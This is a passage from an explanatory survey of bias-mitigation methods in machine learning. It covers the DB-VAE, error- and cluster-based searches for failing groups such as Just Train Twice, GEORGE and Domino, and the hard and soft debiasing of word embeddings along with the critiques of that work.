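In *Dataset Bias Mitigation Through Analysis of CNN Training Scores*, Derman (2021) used the DB-VAE to classify faces as male or female instead of detecting them. The training set held 47,009 images from a public collection, almost evenly divided between men and women. Derman built a test set of 2,736 celebrity photographs in four groups and cropped them to the face to match the training images. The table's last column gives the results of Derman's own method.

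| Accuracy (%) | Plain network | DB-VAE | Score-based resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned men | 99.0 | 98.4 | 63.3 |
| Light-skinned women | 50.8 | 48.7 | 89.6 |
| Dark-skinned men | 96.7 | 98.7 | 63.6 |
| Dark-skinned women | 47.1 | 25.8 | 83.7 |

The DB-VAE misclassified three in four dark-skinned women, far worse than guessing, while accuracy for dark-skinned men rose two points. But on validation images from the original collection, it scored 95.9% to the plain network's 95.2%, so a developer without group labels would have seen a small improvement.

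This is one small study, and several features limit its comparison with the original result. The task is different. According to Derman's equation, the reconstruction and KL losses applied only to images of women. That restriction made sense when the other class was objects and animals, but here both classes are people. Derman removed batch normalisation, a standard component, from the plain network but used the published DB-VAE code unchanged, so the two models differ in more than sampling. The paper reports no repeated runs. Its four group figures for the DB-VAE average 66.5%, but it gives the overall accuracy as 48.7%, so at least one number is wrong.

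Even so, a group can suffer errors without being rare. The plain network failed on women of both skin types, although women made up 49% of the training images. There is no particular reason to expect a method that looks for rare faces to help them. Derman concluded that the training set was weaker on covered faces, lighting, pose and expression than on skin colour.

Derman's alternative, score-based resampling, uses the trained network's scores on its own training images. It selected 3,437 images whose scores were more than 0.15 from the correct answer, added three altered copies of each, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose greatly for women and fell about as much for men. The method also replaced the fixed cut-off between "male" and "female" with a second classifier that works from the network's score, so part of this change may just be that the method answers "female" more often.

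The DB-VAE did better in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias on Facial Expression Recognition* (Amigo Galán, Rivas Perea and Marks, 2023), which used it to sort 32,900 photographs into eight emotions and averaged the results of ten runs. Happiness made up 27.5% of the photographs, disgust 2.4% and contempt 0.4%. Compared with a plain network, the DB-VAE raised accuracy on disgust from 21.5% to 34.1%, on fear from 17.0% to 24.5%, and on contempt from zero to 6.9%. Each test had 13 contemptuous faces, so the DB-VAE identified slightly less than one of them on average. Average accuracy over the eight emotions rose from 35.6% to 38.0%.

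The gains on rare emotions came with losses on the common ones. Accuracy fell from 74.9% to about 67% for happiness and from 40.7% to 33.9% for neutrality, and overall accuracy fell by one percentage point. The original face detector had shown no such loss. Because the emotions were the classes in the training labels, a developer could have given the rare ones more weight directly. Amigo Galán and colleagues mention this option but do not test it.

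Rarer groups tended to suffer more errors in this dataset, though not always, which helps to explain the gains. Surprise was rarer than sadness, yet the plain network recognised surprise 61.8% of the time and sadness only 33.0%. Amigo Galán and colleagues attribute this to the open mouth and wide eyes of a surprised face, which are easy to tell apart from other expressions.

### Searching for errors and clusters

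A model's mistakes are a natural place to start looking for the people it fails. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary classifier for a limited time and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier on data that repeats those examples many times. The first training run is kept short because a network trained for long enough may fit every example, leaving no errors to collect.

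One test used CelebA to train a classifier to decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. Few of the blond people in the collection are men, so an ordinary classifier learns to treat being male as a sign of not being blond. Blond men made up 0.9% of the training data but 9.4% of the errors, and 94.7% of the blond men were in the set of errors. The search therefore finds nearly all the blond men, although most of the examples it collects belong to other groups.

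GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, trains an ordinary classifier, takes the list of numbers that the network computes just before its answer, and divides each class into clusters of similar lists. It then trains a new classifier to minimize the average loss on the worst cluster. The first classifier's answer depends only on those numbers, so if two groups had the same distribution of numbers, it would do equally well on both. If it does worse on one group, the numbers must be distributed differently, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the groups are to separate. The latent variables of a VAE offer no such guarantee, because a VAE is trained to rebuild the image.

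Both methods have been run on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The table shows accuracy on the worst group. "Full group labels" refers to a method that trains directly on the true groups.

| Method | Group labels used | CelebA (%) | Waterbirds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sohoni and colleagues) | None | 40.3 | 63.3 |
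| GEORGE | None | 53.7 | 76.2 |
| GEORGE with features from a pretrained network | None | 87.3 | Below 76.2 |
| Just Train Twice, tuned for average accuracy | None | 40.6 | 62.5 |
| Just Train Twice, tuned for the worst group | For tuning | 81.1 | 86.7 |
| Full group labels (Liu and colleagues) | For training and tuning | 88.9 | 91.4 |

Just Train Twice trains without group labels but needs them to choose settings, such as when to stop training and how many times to repeat the misclassified examples. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, the worst group did about as badly as it did under ordinary training in the other paper. The same happened with two similar methods they tested. However, a small number of labels can be enough, as on CelebA, where 993 labelled examples were sufficient to reach 82.2% accuracy on the worst group.

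GEORGE needs no group labels even for tuning, because it uses accuracy on its worst cluster to estimate accuracy on the worst group. This estimate can be too high. For the ordinary classifier on CelebA, it was 56.7%, when the true figure was 40.3%. Features from a network pretrained on a large general image collection worked much better on CelebA but worse on the other datasets. Sohoni and colleagues leave open how to choose between the two kinds of features without labels. Amini and colleagues likewise give no rule for choosing α without a labelled benchmark.

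### Describing the failing groups in words

A group of photographs is of little use to a developer who can't tell what they have in common, so Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, describes each group with a phrase. It places images and phrases in a shared space using CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions. It then groups images that are close together and on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake. To describe a group, it averages the images' positions, subtracts the average position for the class and finds the nearest phrase.

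Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 cases where they knew which group the model failed on. Domino found 36% of these groups, while earlier methods found at most 23% to 24%. For natural images, it ranked the group's correct name first in about 35% of the cases with a rare group. Domino needs no group labels to run, but Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security, and they recommend continuing to test on accurately labelled, representative data.

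One of their results qualifies the argument for GEORGE. On natural images, clusters built from the failing classifier's own features matched the true groups much less well than clusters built from general-purpose features. The gap was much smaller for misleading correlations. A classifier's internal features will encode whatever it relies on, but they may contain little information about a rare group it has never had to distinguish.

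Newer methods use language models to suggest why a classifier makes errors. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average features of the misclassified images from those of the correctly classified ones, and retrieves the captions or medical reports closest to the difference. GPT-4o uses these sentences to propose features that the classifier may depend on, and LADDER then checks whether errors are more common in images without each feature. On chest X-rays, this again identified chest drains. To correct the classifier, LADDER uses its own guesses about which images have the feature in place of human group labels.

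*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) requires more labelling but explains more. It uses a classifier that first predicts named features, such as "blond hair", and then bases its answer only on those predictions. The errors are then grouped by these features. If the classifier predicted a feature wrongly, that explains the error. If every feature is correct but the answer is still wrong, the likely cause is a combination of features that was rare in training, which separate histograms can miss. In CelebA, for example, blond men without a big nose make up about 1.5% of the men, while blond women without a big nose make up 22% of the women.

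Konforti and colleagues also show that a fluent description can mislead. For one group of misclassified women, Domino's description was "man", while another method produced "native". Their method avoids this by using human labels for the features, so its descriptions can't include a feature that nobody labeled.

According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), clustering often produces incoherent groups because the underlying representations mix several features, so newer methods tag the images first and form groups from the tags. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose patterns of failure and a second model to check them against particular regions of the image. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), people confirm whether selected examples belong to a failing group. For classifying toxic text, this worked with as few as 2% of the labels.

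Any of these searches can turn up groups that appear to have high error rates only by chance. If a program examines 100 groups on which a model does no worse than average, and each has a 5% chance of appearing significantly worse, it will report about five false discoveries. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore requires separating the step that proposes a group from the step that validates it, which a developer can do by testing the proposed group on new data.

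### Finding biased groups of names

First and last names carry information about social groups, so their word embeddings can be used to search for groups without relying on rarity or errors. *What's in a Name?* (2019) sorted the names in a collection of biographies into 12 clusters, using only their word vectors. One cluster held mostly names of white men, another mostly names of white women, and a third mostly Asian names. The paper also used name vectors to reduce bias in predicting people's occupations, without access to their race or gender.

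*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) uses such clusters to search for bias more generally. WEAT requires a researcher to choose the groups and stereotypes in advance. This paper's program instead clusters names from US Social Security records, separately clusters other words into topics such as food, education, occupations and sports, and then generates association tests between the groups of names and the groups of words. The name clusters reflected gender and religion, among other attributes, although the program had no instructions to look for them.

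Having a program search for associations answers the worry that people test only for the biases they think of. The paper's example is caste. An expert in the United States might not consider it, and so would miss a bias against certain Indian surnames. A person still has to decide at the end which associations are objectionable. In a crowdsourcing study of three public embeddings, the associations the program found largely agreed with human stereotypes.

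## The case that gender bias is a direction that can be removed from word vectors

Many developers download ready-made word vectors, so a stereotype in a popular set can reach every program that uses it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore proposed editing the finished vectors. They argued that gender differences lie mostly along one direction, so subtracting it from words such as "nurse", whose definitions do not mention gender, should remove much of the stereotype and preserve the rest of their meaning.

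### Why change the vectors and not society?

Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, where the students' directory pages are nearly identical. Word vectors can improve the search because they place related phrases close together, so a query for "phd student" can match a page that says "graduate research assistant". But they also place computer science terms closer to male names than female names. If two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, the search engine will rank John's page higher. Fewer people will then come across women in computer science, which helps widen the gender gap already present in the text used to train the vectors. They call this effect amplification, but did not measure it in a real search engine.

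One objection is that the vectors merely reflect society, so people should debias society rather than the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues answer that computer systems increasingly rely on word vectors, so less biased vectors could make a small contribution to a less biased society. At the very least, they say, machine learning should not amplify the bias by accident. They accept that an association between programmers and men could be a useful statistic in some applications, but given the risk of discrimination, they recommend that developers "err on the side of neutrality". The search example supports this recommendation, because a ranking that uses the association puts Mary at a disadvantage for a fact about other women.

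### Comparing the vectors with people's stereotypes

Bolukbasi and colleagues used word2vec vectors trained on Google News, which cover 3 million words and phrases. From the 50,000 most frequent, they kept the 26,377 that were short and contained only lower-case letters. They then projected occupation words onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, while those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protege, followed by philosopher and captain.

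To find out whether people share these associations, they asked ten crowd workers in the United States to rate each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The projections and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 means that two lists have the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The projections therefore broadly match people's stereotypes but are an unreliable guide to any single word. The order of the occupations was similar in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two embeddings.

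They also had a program search for analogies by looking for whole pairs of words that differ in the way that "she" and "he" differ. It scores each pair x and y as

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the step from y to x runs parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The distance limit, which for unit vectors means an angle of at most 60 degrees, keeps the two words related in meaning. Without it, the best partner for most words would be "her", because "her" is so strongly female.

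Ten workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. Most of them considered 29 pairs stereotyped, including sewing and carpentry, nurse and surgeon, and softball and baseball. They rated 72 pairs, such as queen and king, as appropriate. The same team had introduced the analogy task and a first debiasing algorithm earlier that year in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016).

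### Finding the gender direction

The difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" is a rough measure of gender, and other pairs are even rougher. For example, "man" is also a verb and appears in the exclamation "oh man!", and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "grandfather a regulation", while "grandmother" cannot. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: three of pronouns (she/he, herself/himself and her/his), the names Mary and John, and six of other words (female/male, woman/man, girl/boy, gal/guy, mother/father and daughter/son).

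They combined the pairs by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Call the ten differences d₁ to d₁₀, each scaled to length 1. The first principal component is the unit vector g that makes

(d₁ · g)² + (d₂ · g)² + … + (d₁₀ · g)²

as large as possible. This g is the gender direction. Suppose for illustration that there are only three differences, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Along the first axis, the squares add up to 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28. Along the second they add up to 0.72. The first axis is the best direction and accounts for 2.28 out of 3, or 76%, of the variance. The second axis picks up whatever makes the pairs disagree.

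Principal component analysis usually starts by subtracting the average from the data. For ten "female minus male" differences, that would remove what they have in common. The published algorithm instead subtracts from each word the midpoint of its pair, so "she" and "he" contribute equal and opposite vectors. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, proved that the result is an ordinary principal component analysis of the recentred words.

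In the Google News vectors, the first component explained most of the variance. With ten random vectors of 300 entries, which would be nearly at right angles to one another, each component would explain roughly a tenth. Other embeddings show the same pattern. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) reports roughly one important gender direction in vectors trained on Wikipedia. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) puts the first component's share at about 48% and the share of the first five together at nearly 80%, so about half of the variation between pairs lies outside the main direction. Some of it comes from second meanings, such as the verb "grandfather", but these figures don't measure how much of the rest concerns gender.

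### Measuring direct bias

Direct bias is the size of a neutral word's component along g. For a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues average it over the set N of gender-neutral words:

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × sum of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over all w in N

Here |N| is the number of words in the set. The bars around the cosine remove its sign, so that a female-leaning word and a male-leaning word do not cancel out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1 the measure is a plain average, so two words with cosines of 0.3 and −0.1 have a direct bias of 0.2. At c = 0 every word with a nonzero cosine counts as 1, which suits applications where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

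For 327 occupation words and c = 1, the direct bias was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this to confirm that many occupations have a substantial component along the gender direction, but they give no baseline. If 300-dimensional unit vectors pointed in random directions, their components along any fixed line would average about 0.05 in absolute value. Real word vectors are not spread evenly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the typical occupation's component is only modestly larger than chance. The evidence for stereotypes comes more from which occupations fall on the male or female side, and from how far the extreme ones lie along the gender direction.

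### Which words should lose their gender?

The simplest treatment would remove gender from every word. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, had independently done this with vectors trained on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers. He removed each word's component along the difference between "he" and "she", then its component along the difference between "man" and "woman". This moved "guy" from the 1,826th closest word to "she" to about the sixth. "Bossy", which had been closest to "pushy", now also lay fairly close to "arrogant" and "cocky".

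Schmidt removed gender from the whole vocabulary to study how students write about men and women. This showed which words students use for each in otherwise similar contexts, such as "genius" for men and "goddess" for women. But a search engine or translation program should still distinguish a queen from a king, so Bolukbasi and colleagues had to decide which words would keep their gender.

The gender direction cannot be the basis for that decision, because it does not separate definitions from stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, such as "menswear", and by stereotype, such as "football". They then guessed each word's gender by whether it lay closer to "she" or to "he", and were right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. "Waitress" and "sewing" both lie on the female side, and it takes a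 dictionary to tell that only "waitress" refers to women.

Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used dictionary definitions to pick out, from their 26,377 words, those whose WordNet definition contained one of 14 terms such as "female", "man" or "wife". They then went through the results by hand to remove words that were not really gendered, such as "mating", whose definition mentions males and females. When in doubt, they treated a word as neutral. For example, they classed "vest" as neutral because people of any gender can wear one, even though its definition mentions men. This left 218 gendered words.

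The choice of which words count as gender-specific is partly subjective, as Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a rabbi can be a woman, and "nursing" is gender-neutral when it means the profession but not when it means nursing a baby. The final list includes "feminism", "handyman", "ballerina" and "diva", which other people might have called neutral, and any stereotype in those words stays in their vectors.

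A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of vectors with a flat boundary, extended the labels to all 3 million words. It learned from the 218 gendered words and the remaining neutral ones. The final list had 6,449 gendered words, and every other word counted as neutral.

The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, but a program that called every word neutral would score about as well, because fewer than 1% of the words were gendered. The F-score of 0.63 is more informative. It combines the share of flagged words that are gendered with the share of gendered words that the classifier finds. If the two shares were equal, the classifier would find about 137 of the 218 gendered words, miss 81 and wrongly flag another 81. Debiasing would then remove gender from the missed words, even though it is part of their definitions, and leave the stereotypes in the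 wrongly flagged words. When the researchers gave the two classes equal weight, accuracy averaged 95%, so the vectors contain information about which words are gendered by definition. The list that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues released with their code is shorter, at 1,441 words, probably because the published command limits the search to the 50,000 most frequent words.

### Neutralising and equalising

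Hard debiasing has two steps. The first, neutralising, takes each gender-neutral word w, subtracts its component along g and scales the result back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

In a three-dimensional embedding where the gender direction g is the first axis, (1, 0, 0), neutralising changes the vector for "nurse" from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8, 0). Rescaling it to unit length gives (0, 1, 0).

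After neutralising, a neutral word can still be more similar to one member of a gendered pair than to the other, because the members may also differ in other directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "babysit", which is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by a wider margin than for other gendered pairs. In the three-dimensional embedding, let "grandmother" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and "babysit" (0, 1, 0). "Babysit" has no gender component, but its similarity is 0.8 to "grandmother" and 0 to "grandfather".

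The second step, equalising, corrects this. For each pair, the program computes the average of the two vectors, μ, and removes the component of μ along g. Call the result ν. The new vectors are

w′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

with a plus sign for the member that lies further towards the female end of g and a minus sign for the other. Both words now share everything except gender, and the square root gives them length 1.

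For the grandparents, μ is (0, 0.4, 0.4). It has no component along g, so ν equals μ. The squared length of ν is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and √(1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.825. "Grandmother" becomes (0.825, 0.4, 0.4) and "grandfather" becomes (−0.825, 0.4, 0.4). The similarity of "babysit" to each is now 0.4.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| babysit | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
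| grandmother | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.825, 0.4, 0.4) |
| grandfather | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.825, 0.4, 0.4) |

After equalising, the vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather" are still about 1.65 apart, but all of that distance is now along the gender direction. This does not affect neutral words, which have no component in that direction, and it preserves analogies such as "she is to grandmother as he is to grandfather".

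The member of each pair that lies further along g gets the plus sign and the other gets the minus, even if both fall on the same side of zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both had components on the female side, perhaps because writers mention "male" mostly where they would expect a woman, as in "male nurse". If each word kept its own sign, both would get a plus and end up with identical vectors.

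After both steps, a neutralised word is exactly as similar to one member of an equalised pair as to the other, because the two members differ only along g and the word has no component along g. If "Mary" and "John" form such a pair, the terms in the search query no longer favour John's page. This holds only for the pairs on the list. Two names that the program has not equalised can still differ in their similarity to "programmer" because they differ along other directions.

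Equalising can also remove distinctions that help a program predict the next word. The program should assign a higher probability to "grandfather a regulation" than to "grandmother a regulation", and equalising "grandfather" and "grandmother" makes that harder.

### A softer version

For such cases, Bolukbasi and colleagues offer soft debiasing, which transforms all the vectors at once and tries to keep them close to the originals. It looks for a matrix T that makes this sum as small as possible:

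‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W holds all the word vectors, N holds those of the neutral words, and B is the gender direction. The first term adds up the squared changes in the dot products between all pairs of words, so it penalises changes to the original similarities. The second term grows with the dot products between the neutral words and the gender direction after the transformation. The user chooses λ to balance the two terms, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2. With 400,000 words, the first term would need a 400,000 by 400,000 table, but they found an equivalent form that needs only a 300 by 300 one.

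They write that a very large λ has exactly the same effect as hard debiasing, but it comes closer to Schmidt's version. T acts on every word, and the thousands of neutral words together span the whole space. The second term can therefore reach zero only if T removes the gender direction entirely, including from "queen" and "king".

### Fewer stereotyped analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the analogy test on the debiased vectors. Workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies from the original embedding to be stereotyped, but only 6% after hard debiasing. The number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to …" with "nurse", while the debiased ones completed it with "physician". Soft debiasing removed fewer of the stereotyped analogies.

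The paper defines a majority as at least five of the ten workers, but the ratings in its appendix match these percentages only with a threshold of six, which gives 29 stereotyped analogies before debiasing and 9 after. With a threshold of five, the counts are 38 and 13. Either way, debiasing removes about two-thirds of them.

All nine remaining pairs contain one of the 218 listed words that neutralising leaves unchanged. They include hostess and bartender, ballerina and dancer, and maid and housekeeper. After equalising, the difference between "she" and "he" lies wholly along g, and the difference between two neutral words has no component along g, so a pair such as nurse and surgeon scores exactly zero and cannot appear among the top analogies. The crowd test confirms that the procedure works as designed, though critics dispute how much analogies reveal about bias.

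Bolukbasi and colleagues also wanted the vectors to remain useful. They checked this with two standard tests of whether related words have similar vectors and a standard set of analogy questions.

| Benchmark score | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, first test | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Similarity, second test | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

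Removing the gender direction hardly changed the benchmark scores. On the full vocabulary of 3 million words, the scores started higher and again changed by less than one point. One reason is that the word vectors themselves change little. A word whose component along g is 0.08, the average for occupations, turns by less than five degrees when it loses that component, and the cosine between its old and new vectors is 0.997. Removing one direction out of 300 does little harm to performance, which is a large part of the method's appeal. By the same reasoning, removing most other single directions would probably not have changed the scores noticeably either.

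Hard debiasing also aimed to reduce indirect bias, which is the similarity between neutral words such as "receptionist" and "softball" that comes from a shared stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues had no correct answers to compare their results with and offered only examples of improvement.

### Is a single straight line enough?

A social stereotype may not lie along a straight line in an embedding. Vargas and Cotterell tested the assumption that it does by building versions of the method that can remove a curved surface. They used kernel principal component analysis, which compares words through a function that acts like a dot product in a space with many more dimensions. A flat subspace in that space can correspond to a curved surface in the original one.

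Vargas and Cotterell compared the linear method with several curved versions on the three gender tests that Caliskan and colleagues had used. The table shows WEAT effect sizes for the linear method and one curved version, based on a bell-shaped function. Vargas and Cotterell neutralised every word, including the gendered ones, because equalising had brought no improvement in their experiments.

| Test and embedding | Original | Linear | Curved |
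|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family, word2vec | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| Mathematics and arts, word2vec | 1.00 | −0.54 | −0.76 |
| Science and arts, word2vec | 1.16 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Career and family, GloVe | 1.75 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Mathematics and arts, GloVe | 1.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Science and arts, GloVe | 1.28 | −1.07 | −1.11 |

The two columns on the right are nearly the same. Another curved version did clearly worse on some tests and left the science score on word2vec almost unchanged at 1.11. Neither approach much changed agreement with human judgements of word similarity. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had assumed, but added that another non-linear method might still do better.

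The method left a strong association between gender and career or family in both embeddings. That test uses first names, while the other two use words such as "she" and "brother", which are close to the pairs that define the gender direction. Names probably differ in more ways than those pairs capture. In GloVe, the association between gender and science or arts reversed, leaving science closer to the female words.

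Removing more directions does not obviously solve the problem. Kresin and colleagues removed the principal components one after another from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. Direct bias fell to nearly zero after the first removal and stayed there, as expected, because it measures projection onto the gender direction. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again. Each additional removal also moved the words further from their original positions, and more of them lost their old neighbours.

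### Race and religion

Bolukbasi and colleagues expected their approach to extend to other stereotypes. When they projected occupations onto the difference between the vectors for "minorities" and "whites", "parliamentarian" and "lawyer" were among those closest to "whites", while "butler" and "footballer" were at the "minorities" end. But race and religion involve more than two groups, so the difference between one pair of groups can't represent all of them.

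Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, solved this by replacing the pairs with larger sets, such as "church", "mosque" and "synagogue". The program subtracts the average of each set from its members, pools the results and takes the first few principal components. These span a bias subspace, used in place of the gender direction. Neutralising removes a word's component along each of them. Three groups need at least two directions, because equalising on a single line leaves only two possible positions, so two of the three religions would end up with the same vector.

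Manzini and colleagues trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences from Reddit users in the United States. To measure bias, they averaged the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between words for the groups and words that should have nothing to do with them, such as "violent". They called the result mean average cosine similarity, or MAC, although it averages distances. A score of 1 means the words are unrelated on average.

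| MAC score | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

Every score moved towards 1, and the changes were statistically significant. However, an average over all the groups cannot show whether they have become more alike. In the grandparents example, "babysit" had similarities of 0.8 and 0 before equalising and 0.4 and 0.4 afterwards. The difference disappeared but the average stayed at 0.4, so a MAC score would have shown no improvement.

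Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness*, got a similar result when they applied hard debiasing to religion in the Google News vectors. The WEAT score, which compares groups, fell from 0.395 to 0.001, but the MAC score's distance from its ideal value fell only from 0.118 to 0.110. They suspected that removing the subspace so harshly had introduced new bias. A simpler explanation is that equalising makes the groups alike without moving them, on average, away from the other words.

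Schlender and Spanakis also trained a classifier to tell positive words from negative ones, and used it to estimate how negative the terms for each religion were. It rated terms for Islam as the most negative with the original vectors, but after hard debiasing it gave the three religions almost equal ratings in all three embeddings they tested. This result also follows from how hard debiasing works, because a linear classifier trained only on neutralised words gives no weight to the bias subspace, and equalised words differ only within that subspace. Overall, they preferred conceptor debiasing, which weakens the biased directions instead of deleting them and did well on all three of their measures.

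The vectors of Manzini and colleagues stayed usable after hard debiasing. Scores for labelling parts of speech fell by 1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the bias removed, while scores for recognising names and dividing sentences into phrases rose slightly. Manzini and colleagues doubted that many of these changes were statistically significant. They also warned that their word lists came from research on stereotypes in the United States and might not suit other cultures. They found that occupations with similar religious associations still tended to have similar neighbours after hard debiasing, as Gonen and Goldberg had reported for gender.

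## The case that removing the direction only hides the bias

Hard debiasing makes "nurse" equally similar to "she" and "he", but it leaves "nurse" close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that this closeness is part of the bias. In their view, the gender direction measures a word's association with a gender well but does not determine it. Stereotyped words stay grouped together after the direction is removed, so a program can still learn their gender associations from the grouping.

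### Similarity that comes from gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", and that deleting every gendered word from the embedding would not change this. They called such links between neutral words indirect bias.

To measure it, they split each word vector w into its component along the gender direction and the remainder, w⊥. For two words w and v of length 1, the share of their similarity that comes from gender is

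β(w, v) = ( w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖) ) / (w · v)

The inner fraction is the similarity of the two words after neutralising. β is therefore the proportion of the original similarity that is lost when the gender direction is removed.

Suppose gender is the first axis, "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Their similarity is 0.36 + 0.512 = 0.872. Removing the first axis and restoring the lengths gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), whose similarity is 0.80. The similarity falls by 0.072, so β is 0.072 / 0.872, or about 8%. Both words have lost a large gender component but are still nearly as similar as before.

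The published examples have much higher values. For "softball", β was 67% with "receptionist", 38% with "homemaker" and 35% with "waitress". For "football", it was 42% with "maestro" and 31% with "businessman". It was only 2% between "football" and "footballer", because those words are similar for reasons unrelated to gender.

These values can be so high because β is a share of the total similarity, which may itself be small. If two words have components of 0.3 and 0.2 along the gender direction, the direction contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to their similarity. When the total similarity is 0.09, β is about 64%, but when it is 0.5, β is only about 6%. The gender direction can therefore account for most of a small similarity but very little of the similarity between close neighbours.

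After hard debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" joined "pitcher" as the occupations furthest towards "softball", and "receptionist", "waitress" and "homemaker" moved down the list. "Bookkeeper" only slipped from second place to fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues described such changes as promising qualitative improvements. β cannot measure the overall effect, because once neutral words have no component along the gender direction, β is zero for every pair of them, however closely the stereotyped words still cluster.

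### A method that trains new vectors

Gonen and Goldberg tested two methods, hard debiasing and GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe). Zhao, Zhou and colleagues introduced GN-GloVe in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018). They argued that hard debiasing relies on a classifier to identify neutral words, so the classifier's mistakes carry over into the vectors. They also argued that it removes gender information that can be essential in fields such as medicine.

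GN-GloVe instead trains vectors from scratch and reserves one coordinate of each for gender, which users can later keep or drop. Training makes this total as small as possible:

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe loss, which is small when the dot products between vectors match the logarithms of how often the words occur together. J_D falls as words that are male by definition move away from words that are female by definition in the reserved coordinate. J_E concerns the other coordinates. For each neutral word, it takes the dot product of those coordinates with a gender direction and adds up the squares:

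J_E = sum of (g · w)² over the neutral words

The program estimates the gender direction g at the start of each epoch by averaging the differences between female words and their male counterparts. J_E pushes neutral words towards a right angle with g. Neutralising puts them at exactly a right angle, but J_E may not, because training must balance it against two other aims.

In vectors trained on English Wikipedia, the average projection of occupation words onto the difference between "he" and "she" was 0.080 for ordinary GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for GloVe after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at telling definitions from stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues tested which of four word pairs best matched "he" and "she" in each embedding. The best match was a definitional pair, such as "waiter" and "waitress", 97.7% of the time for GN-GloVe, compared with 84.1% for hard debiasing and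 80.2% for ordinary GloVe. On 40 questions built from two pairs that were not used to train GN-GloVe, GN-GloVe scored 75%, hard debiasing 25% and ordinary GloVe 57.5%.

Both methods define success in nearly the same way, as a small projection onto a gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg accepted that hard debiasing achieves this perfectly for neutral words, but they objected to defining success this way.

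### What survived debiasing

Removing the gender direction changes most similarities only slightly. The dot product of two occupations with the average component of 0.08 along that direction falls by 0.0064, and even for two strongly stereotyped words with components of 0.3, it falls by only 0.09. Gonen and Goldberg write that most pairs of words keep their previous similarity almost by definition.

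Gonen and Goldberg compared each debiased embedding with its biased counterpart, which was the original Google News embedding for hard debiasing and ordinary GloVe trained on the same text for GN-GloVe. They excluded the words that each method lists as gendered, which left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. A word's "original bias" is its projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" in the biased embedding.

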